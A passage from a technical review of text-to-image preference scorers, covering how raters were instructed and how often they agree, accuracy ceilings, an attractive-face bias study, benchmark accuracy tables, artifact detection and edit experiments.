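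ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, has the most elaborate procedure. Xu and colleagues tell raters to judge alignment (the match with the prompt), fidelity (whether things have the right shape and parts) and harmlessness. Raters first give each image marks from 1 to 7, then tick off problems such as malformed bodies, and finally rank the images. The system rejects a ranking that contradicts the marks. Fidelity usually outweighs alignment here too. Beauty affects the fidelity mark, because the top mark is for pictures that are "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors.

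Raters for HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities and choose the image they prefer. Their guideline, reproduced in the supplement to HPSv3, includes a tip against considering only how well the image matches the text.

None of the guides for paid raters makes following the prompt the main criterion. When a scorer prefers a pretty image that gets the prompt wrong, it may have learned to apply the criteria the raters were given. Many raters read the prompts in machine translation. Wu and colleagues warn their raters that names may be mistranslated, and Xu and colleagues tell theirs to look up unfamiliar artists and styles in a search engine.

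The developers also screened the raters. Xu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 image pairs, and applicants had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs. An applicant who generally agrees with the artists on 77% of pairs would fail this test about half the time. Wu and colleagues were more lenient and would hire people with unusual rankings if they could explain them. Screening removes careless raters, but it can also remove people with uncommon tastes. The published agreement figures therefore probably overstate how much the general public would agree.

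### How often raters agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time.

Agreement depends at least as much on the images as on the raters. In the HPDv2 test set, where ten people ranked each group of images, two raters agreed 78.1% of the time on average. They agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues found that raters generally agreed less when the generators were similar in quality. If that still holds, people probably disagree a lot about images from today's leading generators, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

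Agreement between annotators also depends on the question. In *Pref-GRPO*, five annotators answered yes or no to whether an image met one specific requirement. Their agreement was 0.88 for requirements about text.

Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and conclude that their annotation is more reliable. This comparison is hard to interpret, partly because they don't give a formula for convergence. The 59.9% is far below the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues found on their own test set, so the two figures presumably measure different things. HPDv3 also deliberately covers a wide range of quality, from good photographs to the output of old generators, and people easily agree about a pair from opposite ends of that range.

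### The ceiling on accuracy

If people disagree with each other, no scorer can agree with all of them. Suppose that each pair has an image that people on the whole prefer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it. Setting this equal to the 65% agreement among ImageReward's annotators gives

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.65, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.65 - 1}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

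A perfect scorer, one that always identifies the generally preferred image, would therefore match a single rater's choice only about 77% of the time.

This calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, that they are all equally reliable, that there are no ties, and that every pair is equally difficult. The last assumption is clearly false, as the HPDv2 figures show, and it makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 30% of the pairs and the rest are pure toss-ups. Two raters then still agree 65% of the time (0.30 + 0.35), but a perfect scorer also gets only 65%. These are the two extremes. For an agreement rate $a$, the ceiling against single labels lies somewhere in the range

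$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right).$$

HPDv2 allows a rough check. Its agreement of 78.1% implies a ceiling between 78% and 87%, and Wu and colleagues found that a single rater matched the average ranking 85.0% of the time, which is within that range. ImageReward's data fit less well. Xu and colleagues report that single annotators matched the majority verdict only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched each other, which shouldn't happen under this model. Tied votes may have been counted as mismatches, but the paper doesn't explain the result, so the 65–77% range for ImageReward is only a rough guide.

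The ceiling is higher if each label combines several people's votes. With $p = 0.77$, the majority of three raters picks the generally preferred image about 87% of the time, and the majority of nine about 97%. Dropping disputed pairs also helps. If two people judge each pair and only the pairs they agree on are kept, about 92% of the remaining labels are right, though this discards 35% of the pairs. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be excellent against single labels like ImageReward's but mediocre against the majority of nine. However, a majority vote only corrects errors. If people are evenly divided over a pair, the majority of nine is as arbitrary as a single vote, and dropping the pair hides the disagreement.

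Most of the training labels are single judgements. One person ranked each group in HPDv2's training set, and each prompt in ImageRewardDB went to one annotator, whose work an inspector checked. Tests of whether training can cope with noisy labels should therefore use the error rate of a single rater. *Pref-GRPO* flips 10% of the comparison results at random during training and calls this roughly typical of human disagreement. But two raters who each err 10% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. The 65% agreement in ImageReward's data corresponds to each rater erring 23% of the time, so the experiment tests much less noise than that data contains.

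Random flips are also a poor model of disagreement that has reasons behind it. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, some from taste and, in Pick-a-Pic, some from missing information. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, the judges scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point when only the prediction or only the label is a tie. The judges saw the prompt but, like a scorer, didn't know what the user had been hoping for.

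To separate carelessness from taste, researchers would have to ask the same people again, or at least know who made each choice. Wu and colleagues say they can't tell the two apart in most cases, and their dataset doesn't record which annotator made each choice.

### An experiment with faces

The ceiling calculation also can't detect a bias that all raters share. Such a bias makes raters agree more, so the calculation counts it as part of the preference that a perfect scorer should learn. To find it, researchers have to vary the thing people might be biased about. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett) did this for facial attractiveness.

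The researchers recruited 51 people through the online platform Prolific and kept the data from 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator called RelayDiffusion. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

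The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set. Neither can contain generation errors, so the attractiveness of the face should make no difference if participants were judging only how well a generator had done. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all the sets. The averages tended to be above zero, meaning that participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, both when told to judge the quality of the image (fidelity, p = 0.0018) and when told to rank by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association.

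The association was stronger under the aesthetic wording, but the evidence for this is much weaker (p = 0.028). The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, the direction makes sense, and it fits the finding that ImageReward, whose raters had the instructions least concerned with aesthetics, favours attractive faces less than the other scorers do. Participants who took longer also tended to show less bias, but not to a statistically significant degree. If this tendency is real, it would matter for datasets whose raters work fast. In the two examples in the HPSv3 supplement, raters took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds per pair, and the fastest took about one second.

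These p-values are evidence of an association, but they don't measure its size, and the paper doesn't report effect sizes for this part. The cause of the association is also uncertain. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have given high ratings to faces they had already decided to favour. Photographic quality could also contribute, because good lighting and a flattering angle make a person look more attractive and improve the photograph. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the real photographs carried the label "blurry", but this doesn't rule out differences in lighting or angle.

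### From individual choices to a leaderboard

To gauge the size of the effect, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with two teams. One team consisted of less attractive real faces, with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the other of more attractive generated faces, with an average of 67.9. Both teams started with an Elo rating of 1500. The simulation replayed the choices as matches in random order and updated the Elo ratings after each one. The researchers then averaged the final Elo ratings over 10,000 runs.

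The generated faces finished at 1561.9 and the real ones at 1438.1, a lead of about 124 points, which implies that the generated face would win about 67 of 100 comparisons. The lead was 117 points among participants who judged fidelity and 131 among those who judged aesthetics, so the wording made little difference here. When Mannering and colleagues instead paired more attractive real faces with less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, or about 52 wins in 100. But the gap in attractiveness was also smaller, at 9.8 rating points instead of 33.8.

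The paper gives each rating with a standard error of 0.6, but this measures only the variation between random orderings of the same choices. More simulation runs would shrink it without adding any participants. It doesn't include the uncertainty that matters, which comes from having 47 people.

The teams are also artificial, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation picks the faces by the participants' own attractiveness ratings, so if those ratings partly reflect the earlier rankings, the selection itself produces some of the result. All the generated faces came from one generator, and no real generator makes only attractive faces while its competitor makes only plain ones. A real leaderboard also includes prompts without faces, such as landscapes and logos. If a generator won 67% of comparisons on the tenth of prompts that involve a face and 50% on the rest, its overall win rate would be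 51.7%, a lead of about 12 Elo points. The simulation shows that the effect could matter on a leaderboard, mainly one for portraits, but doesn't estimate how much the effect distorts any existing leaderboard.

### Is a biased scorer a bad proxy?

Several scorers have apparently learned from their training data to favour attractive faces. Whether this is a failure depends on what the scorers are supposed to stand in for.

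A scorer that favours attractive faces succeeds as a stand-in for the visitors to Pick-a-Pic, who were asked which image they personally preferred and could reasonably choose the one with the nicer face. It fails as a stand-in for a judgement of image quality, because how attractive a person is has no bearing on how sharp the photograph is. The participants who were asked to rank images by fidelity were answering a somewhat different question. A scorer trained on their answers can get better at predicting the labels while getting worse at measuring fidelity, and no test against labels from the same kind of rater would reveal this.

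A developer comparing two image generators probably doesn't want a scorer to favour the one that makes everyone good-looking, and someone who asks for a tired old fisherman doesn't want a face chosen to suit the average rater's taste. Mannering and colleagues' participants saw no prompts, so we can't tell from the study how much a prompt like that would have changed their choices.

Even a scorer that reproduces the bias exactly can lead to more biased output. If people choose the more attractive face 67% of the time, the correct score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.7, which still gives the less attractive face a 33% chance of being chosen. But best-of-n keeps the image with the highest score, so, other things being equal, it picks the more attractive face every time.

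### Averaging over different tastes

The same thing happens to any minority taste. If 60% of people prefer vivid colours and 40% prefer muted ones, vivid images get the higher score, and tuning a generator to that score pushes it towards making vivid images for everyone.

The averaging doesn't always favour the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to ranking the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each alternative by how often it beats the others. Suppose people compare three images, with every pair coming up equally often. 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but A wins 60% of its comparisons while B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), so B gets the highest score. Without C in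 the collection, A would have come first. A real scorer is trained on only a few pairs for most images and generalises between them, so it won't follow the Borda count exactly, but the example shows how the order of two images can depend on which others were in the data.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) provides some evidence that raters disagree partly because their tastes differ. It tests scorers on pairs of images about which users made opposite choices. A scorer that gives each image the same score for every user does no better than chance on these pairs, because agreeing with one user means disagreeing with the other. The paper's own scorer, which also takes a profile of the user as input, correctly predicted 61.44% of these choices for users it had seen in training and 55.23% for new ones. A profile would not help if the disagreements came only from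 carelessness, so at least some of them must reflect stable differences between people. The gain over chance is modest, though, especially for new users. Most of the disagreement may be noise, or the profiles may capture taste poorly.

This also means the ceiling above applies only to scorers that have no information about who is judging. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes another way to avoid it. A VLM receives a record of one user's past choices, infers which qualities that user seems to care about, scores the new images on those qualities, and predicts which one the user will choose.

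*TASTE* (2026), which presents a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphic design, instead defends a single scorer for everyone. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rarer than they would be if the designers had ranked the images at random. The paper concludes from this that the designers don't form factions, so separate scorers would have nothing to learn.

Rare cycles are good evidence that the designers weren't choosing at random, but weak evidence that they shared one taste. Suppose three of five designers rank four images A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The two groups have exactly opposite tastes, yet the majority preferences contain no cycle, because the first group wins every vote.

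*TASTE* is more convincing when it recommends soft labels weighted by agreement, so that a three-to-two vote, for instance, could count as 0.6 instead of a clear win. With that label, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of about 0.4, whereas with a label that records only the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels therefore preserve how divided people were, but not who was on which side, and a scorer trained on them still gives the minority's favourite the lower score.

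## Tests on held-out human choices

Researchers normally measure a preference scorer's pairwise accuracy by holding back some of the human choices during training and checking how often the scorer agrees with them. Guessing gives 50%, and even the best possible scorer stays below 100% because raters disagree with each other.

### Each scorer's own data

Ma and colleagues compared HPSv3 with its predecessors on four sets of held-out pairs. The table lists the scorers by accuracy on HPDv3, from lowest to highest. The last row comes from Yang and colleagues. CLIP is the original network without preference training. All figures are percentages.

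| Scorer | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv2 test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 (65.1 in a re-test) | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

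Percentages are comparable only within a column, because the test sets differ in difficulty. Every preference scorer here does best on HPDv2, where many pairs match an image from a decent generator with one from a much weaker generator, and raters mostly agree. PickScore beats HPSv2 by 6.7 points on the Pick-a-Pic test set but loses to it by 4.1 points on ImageReward's and 3.5 on HPDv2's. ImageReward trails HPSv2 by 0.6 points on its own test set and by 2.7 to 9.3 points on the others.

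These scorers differ in design as well as in training data. Ma and colleagues separated the two by training HPSv3's network on one collection at a time:

| Training data | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv2 test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPDv2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
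| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Each of the first three versions beats the other two by 1.8 to 6.2 points on the test set from the collection it was trained on. This is roughly as expected, since the raters answered different questions about different images. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, the version trained on Pick-a-Pic scores about the same as PickScore, a much smaller model (70.6% against 70.5%).

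HPSv3's full training mixture contains pairs from all four collections, so none of these tests shows how it performs on an unfamiliar one. HPSv3 loses only 8.5 points between HPDv2 and HPDv3, while PickScore loses 14.2 and MPS about 19. This smaller drop seems to come from the training data, though Ma and colleagues present it as a sign of robustness. Of the three, only HPSv3 had trained on HPDv3 pairs, and the same network trained only on HPDv2 loses 15.7 points, about as much as PickScore.

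### The re-test of HPSv3

Yang and colleagues ran the released HPSv3 model on the Pick-a-Pic test set under that dataset's official protocol and got 65.1%, not the published 72.8%. Neither paper explains the difference.

One candidate is the treatment of tied pairs, on which a scorer that picks an image gets only half a point. If Ma and colleagues left the ties out, their figure would be higher. A rough estimate is possible, because the chance level on this test is 56.8%. Always answering "tie" would earn exactly that if 13.6% of the labels were ties. A scorer that is right about 72.8% of the remaining pairs and never predicts a tie then scores

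$$0.864 \times 72.8\% + 0.136 \times 50\% = 69.7\%.$$

So ties could account for about 3 of the 7.7 points. The rest might come from different image preprocessing, a different selection of test pairs, or released weights that differ from those Ma and colleagues tested. Overlap between training and test pairs can't explain it, because the released model would have benefited from the overlap too.

The discrepancy determines whether HPSv3 beats PickScore on PickScore's own data. It wins at 72.8% but loses by more than 5 points at 65.1%. Yang and colleagues' statement that DiT-Reward outperforms HPSv3 on all four benchmarks also depends on the lower figure. On the other three benchmarks, DiT-Reward leads by only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 points, far less than the 7.7-point gap between the two measurements of HPSv3.

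### Images from newer generators

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from the output of more recent generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It has 1,000 pairs for text-to-image generation. Nine VLMs first judged every candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because easy pairs do little to separate good scorers from mediocre ones. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers also removed pairs whose ratings conflicted or showed only a weak preference, about half of the total. The annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the pairs that remained.

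The preference scorers did poorly. ImageReward scored 54.0%, HPSv2 54.7%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about ±3 points, so ImageReward is barely distinguishable from guessing, and HPSv3 isn't clearly ahead of PickScore. General VLM judges did better. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1%, GPT-5 70.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the scorers are out of date, because several of them were trained on images from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. This is plausible, but the test also differs from older ones in other ways. It leaves out easy pairs, which lowers nearly every model's accuracy, so HPSv3's fall from 76.9% on HPDv3 to 60.2% here doesn't measure the effect of age. But the filter can't explain why the VLM judges did better. GPT-5 was one of the nine filtering models, so the filter presumably removed many pairs GPT-5 would have got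 right, yet GPT-5 still beat HPSv3 by 10 points.

Accuracy also depends on the prompts. According to the conference supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, judges do worst on prompts from WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge, where their accuracy ranges from 47% to 66%. For example, an image for the WISE prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. A scorer that hasn't learned this can't judge the image properly, however recent its training data.

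In 57.4% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator. Best-of-n and RL fine-tuning depend on comparisons like these, and they are harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one, and Qwen3-VL-32B on 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the best VLM judges. If HPSv3 had a gap of 9 points, its overall agreement of 60.2% would mean about 65% on pairs from different generators and 56% on pairs from the same one.

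More recent scorers have done better on this test. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, report 72.0% for a VLM that first writes weighted criteria for the prompt and then marks both images on each. They also list UnifiedReward-Flex, another VLM-based scorer, at 69.2%. RubricRM's training data include images from newer generators such as Seedream 5.0, so its lead over HPSv3 could come from the data, the design or both.

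Accuracy also depends on how researchers prompt a model. *VIEScore2* (2026) presents an evaluator that points to the parts of an image behind its scores, and reports 57.4% accuracy for both this evaluator and PickScore. It reports 61.4% for GPT-5.6-terra, well below what Hu and colleagues found for the older GPT-5. This is probably because *VIEScore2* compares separate scores for the two images, whereas Hu and colleagues showed the model both images at once.

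The labels can make just as much difference. Kan and colleagues tested the same scorers on GenAI-Bench, another collection of human choices, and on a version called GenAI-Bench-Verified. HPSv3 rose from 70.9% to 81.0% and RubricRM from 74.1% to 84.5%, presumably because the verified version has fewer doubtful labels. The prompts in these tests may also be too easy, because Ban and colleagues consider those in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* simpler than what real users type.

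### Whether scorers go out of date

*HPSv3++* makes the most direct case that scorers become outdated as new generators appear. It used Qwen-Image, whose images were not in HPSv3's training data, to generate six images per prompt. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetics, and each best–worst pair became a test or training example. HPSv3 ranked 74.8% of the aesthetic test pairs correctly and 73.3% of the prompt-following ones.

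Compared with its 76.9% on HPDv3, this looks like very mild ageing. But the filter mentioned earlier, which discarded a human label when HPSv3 and a VLM judge both disagreed with it, covered the test pairs too. Every pair it removed was therefore one that HPSv3 had got wrong. The aesthetic pairs shrank from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If the filter removed all of the missing pairs, and the test pairs were typical, HPSv3's accuracy before filtering was

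$$0.748 \times \frac{117}{164} \approx 53\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.733 \times \frac{95}{145} \approx 48\%.$$

The real figures are probably higher, because the researchers also removed some unsuitable prompts. Still, HPSv3 may have done much worse on the new images than the paper's figures suggest. Results from a version of HPSv3 rebuilt on a newer VLM also suggest this. That version did slightly better than the original on HPDv3 (77.6%) but got only about 67% on both new test sets, perhaps because the filter had removed the original's mistakes but not the rebuilt version's.

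Some of the discarded labels were surely careless, which would make these estimates too pessimistic. Each new pair also comes from a single generator, whereas HPDv3 mostly compares images from different generators. Isolating the effect of ageing would require comparing same-generator pairs from an old generator with such pairs from a new one.

The paper also measures how widely HPSv3's scores vary among images for the same prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator familiar to HPSv3, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image. The researchers interpret the smaller spread as a sign of unfamiliarity, but a better generator may also make images of more even quality. After HPSv3 was trained on the new human labels, the spread roughly doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image and barely changed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scorer was responding more strongly to differences among Qwen-Image's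 pictures, but that doesn't by itself mean it ranked them better, since doubling every score would also double the spread without changing the order.

The finished HPSv3++ does better than HPSv3 on recent images and slightly worse on ImageReward's old test set (66.0% against 66.8%). On HPDv3 it reaches 86.7%, nearly 10 points above HPSv3. Accuracy on HPDv3 was only 76.5% after the first stage of training, which introduced the new human labels, so those labels don't seem to explain the gain. The increase came in the second stage, which added unlabelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. Part of the loss in that stage ranks images from different generators, apparently on the assumption that the stronger generator's image is better.

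A scorer can gain accuracy on HPDv3 by learning to recognise generators, because most pairs compare images from two different generators and the better generator's image usually wins. This can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy also rose from 79.8% to 88.1% on the prompt-following pairs, which all come from Qwen-Image. Still, the 86.7% may overstate how well HPSv3++ judges individual images.

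### Can the scorers detect artifacts?

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) noticed distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and similar artifacts in images from generators fine-tuned on various scorers. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they tested whether the scorers penalise such errors at all. They put together 202 pairs of images in which both images have the same prompt but only one contains artifacts, according to human annotators. Typical prompts are "a photo of a bird above a scissors" and "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair".

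A scorer gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows six of the nine scorers that Hong and colleagues tested. The last column, which excludes ties, is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53.5% |
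| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78.2% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 41.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78.0% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 80.5% |

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model (VLM) fine-tuned to rate images, Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP that does not use the prompt, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.

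For a scorer that guesses, the 95% margin of error on 202 pairs is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{202}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points either way. HPSv2's 53% is well within that, so the test gives no evidence that HPSv2 can tell clean images from faulty ones. It doesn't prove that HPSv2 is completely blind to artifacts either, since a true accuracy of 58% would also fit the data. Aesthetic Score's 42% is just outside the margin on the other side, which suggests that it actually favours the images with artifacts. ImageReward is clearly better than chance, and its 14-point lead over HPSv2 is too large to put down to luck.

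UnifiedReward's 65% is harder to interpret because it gave both images the same score in 92 pairs, and each tie counts as half a point, the same as a coin toss would earn on average. When it scored the images differently, it was right 78% of the time, almost as often as the best scorer in the table. A tie also doesn't push a generator toward either image, whereas a wrong choice rewards the artifact.

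ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own scorer, asks a VLM whether the image contains artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the question using about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't state whether those images are separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% could be too favourable.

ImageReward's good result is surprising, given that it was the weakest preference scorer on HPDv3 and *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. This may be because its raters had to check for malformed bodies and other specific problems before ranking the images. But the test doesn't measure overall preference. The two images in a pair are separate generations, so they can also differ in colour, composition and fidelity to the prompt. Someone might reasonably prefer a lovely picture with a slightly bent chair leg to a dull one without errors, but a scorer that ranked the pair that way would be marked wrong.

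### What the percentage leaves out

Accuracy counts a narrow miss and a large one as the same mistake. Hong and colleagues print HPSv2's scores for four of their pairs, and in all four the image with artifacts scores higher. In the pair for a wooden table and a fabric hat, the faulty image has a cosine of 0.2893 and the other has 0.2878. Multiplying this gap by 100 and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted chance of about 54% that people would choose the faulty image. In the pair for a handbag to the left of a toaster, the cosines are 0.2896 and 0.2272, and the predicted chance is more than 99%. Each counts as one error in the table above, but in RL fine-tuning the second could push the generator much harder towards faulty images.

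A scorer can also predict human choices accurately without a good understanding of what an image shows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tests scorers on visual understanding as well as on ImageReward's pairs. On three of its measures, PickScore gets between 50% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 gets 63% to 86% on the same three, but its visual understanding is substantially worse than that of the VLM Ma and colleagues built it on. Preference training made it better at predicting choices but weakened its visual understanding, which one would expect a good judge of images to need.

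Test sets also contain only existing images, so they can't show how a scorer rates the new kinds of image a generator may produce after tuning. Ban and colleagues note that scorers remain largely insensitive to properties that votes seldom reflect, such as whether every requested object is present. A test drawn from the same votes seldom checks those properties either. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark correlates strongly with results in best-of-8 selection, but they tested seven VLM judges and no preference scorers, and choosing among eight images is a mild form of optimisation.

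### Ranking generators instead of images

When people use a scorer to compare generators, they need its average scores to rank the generators correctly, even if it misjudges some pairs of images. To test this, Ma and colleagues generated images for 12,000 prompts with 11 generators and compared each scorer's ranking of the generators with a human one. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. HPSv3 reached 0.94, HPSv2 0.87, PickScore 0.81, ImageReward 0.77 and CLIP 0.30.

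They also give Kendall's correlation, which is easier to relate to accuracy because it is calculated from pairs of generators. HPSv3's correlation of 0.82 means it orders about 91% of those pairs as people do, although it ranks only 77% of image pairs correctly on HPDv3.

Averaging can explain the difference. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's in a share $p$ of pairs, and the scorer agrees with them in a share $a$, regardless of which generator made the preferred image. The scorer then prefers A's image in a share $q$ of pairs, where

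$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $p$ is 60% and $a$ is 65%, $q$ is 53%. The scorer understates A's advantage but still puts A ahead. With 1,000 prompts, it has about a 97% chance of getting the order right, and with 12,000 it is practically certain to.

The assumption that errors are unrelated to the generator is crucial. Suppose instead that B makes more saturated images and the scorer rates saturated images higher, so it matches people's choices 80% of the time when they prefer B's image but only 55% of the time when they prefer A's. Its overall accuracy is still $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 65\%$, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from the previous scorer. But it scores A's image higher in only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 41\%$ of pairs, so it ranks B first, and adding more prompts makes this wrong ranking more certain.

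The correlation of 0.94 is some evidence that HPSv3's errors didn't strongly favour particular generators in this comparison. But it is based on only 11 generators. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.98, which includes HPSv2's value. The generators also differ greatly in quality, with Stable Diffusion 2 averaging −0.24 on HPSv3 while each of the top four averages between 10.26 and 10.55. Ranking Stable Diffusion 2 last is easy and raises the correlation, but developers usually want to know the order of the top few.

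A scorer could even rank generators perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1, by recognising which generator made each image and giving all of that generator's images the same score. It would be useless for best-of-n, where all the candidates come from one generator. Real scorers aren't that extreme, but their correlations over a wide range of quality can still look much better than their accuracy on close pairs. Scores from *VIEScore2* have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with human ratings on 2,000 examples from EvalMuse, a collection of rated generated images, but the same evaluator got only 57.4% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

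## Experiments that change one thing in an image

The two images in an ordinary test pair differ in dozens of ways, so a wrong ranking seldom reveals what misled the scorer. An edit experiment removes most of this ambiguity. The researcher takes an image $y$, alters one attribute to get $y'$, keeps the prompt $x$ the same, and computes

$$\Delta = s(x,y') - s(x,y).$$

Subtracting the original image's score from the edited image's score gives $\Delta$. The subtraction cancels the unknown constant that differs between prompts, and the effect of most things the two images share. If $\Delta$ is usually positive when a face is made to look younger, something about that edit raises the score.

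When an edit changes the score, it is hard to tell why. The scorer may have copied a bias from its raters, or it may give too little weight to a prompt that asks for the opposite. It may also be responding to traces of the edit, such as a smeared patch or skin that doesn't fit the lighting, instead of the attribute. Fixing a copied bias requires asking raters different questions or correcting the score, while fixing a neglected prompt requires different training. If the cause is editing traces, the experiment needs improving, and the scorer may not be at fault, since people would mark down a botched edit too.

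### Making faces more attractive

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* follows its user study with an edit experiment on 100 CelebA-HQ photographs. Mannering and colleagues edited the faces with a Diffusion Autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a vector and rebuilds the image from it. Shifting the vector in a direction associated with pale skin, for example, gives a paler version of the same face. They edited each face four times for each of 40 attributes, at random strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, producing 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with edit strength.

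| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Strongest correlations with other edits |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |

Attractiveness has the strongest correlation for every scorer except ImageReward, where it ranks fourth. These correlations measure how consistently the score follows the edit, not how much the edit changes it, so HPSv2.1 doesn't necessarily give attractive faces a bigger bonus than HPSv3 does. Each correlation comes from only 400 images of 100 people, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.49 could easily be due to chance.

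The bias probably comes from preference training rather than the backbones. Mannering and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP and on the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which learned from ratings of single images, and attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for either. CLIP's scores fell with heavier makeup (−0.33) and lipstick (−0.31). PickScore started from a CLIP network, but its correlation with lipstick is +0.51.

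It is less certain that attractiveness itself is responsible. People labelled attractive in CelebA also tend to be younger and slimmer, and an edit towards "attractive" may add those features too. It could also produce cleaner images than an edit in the other direction. The paper acknowledges both problems.

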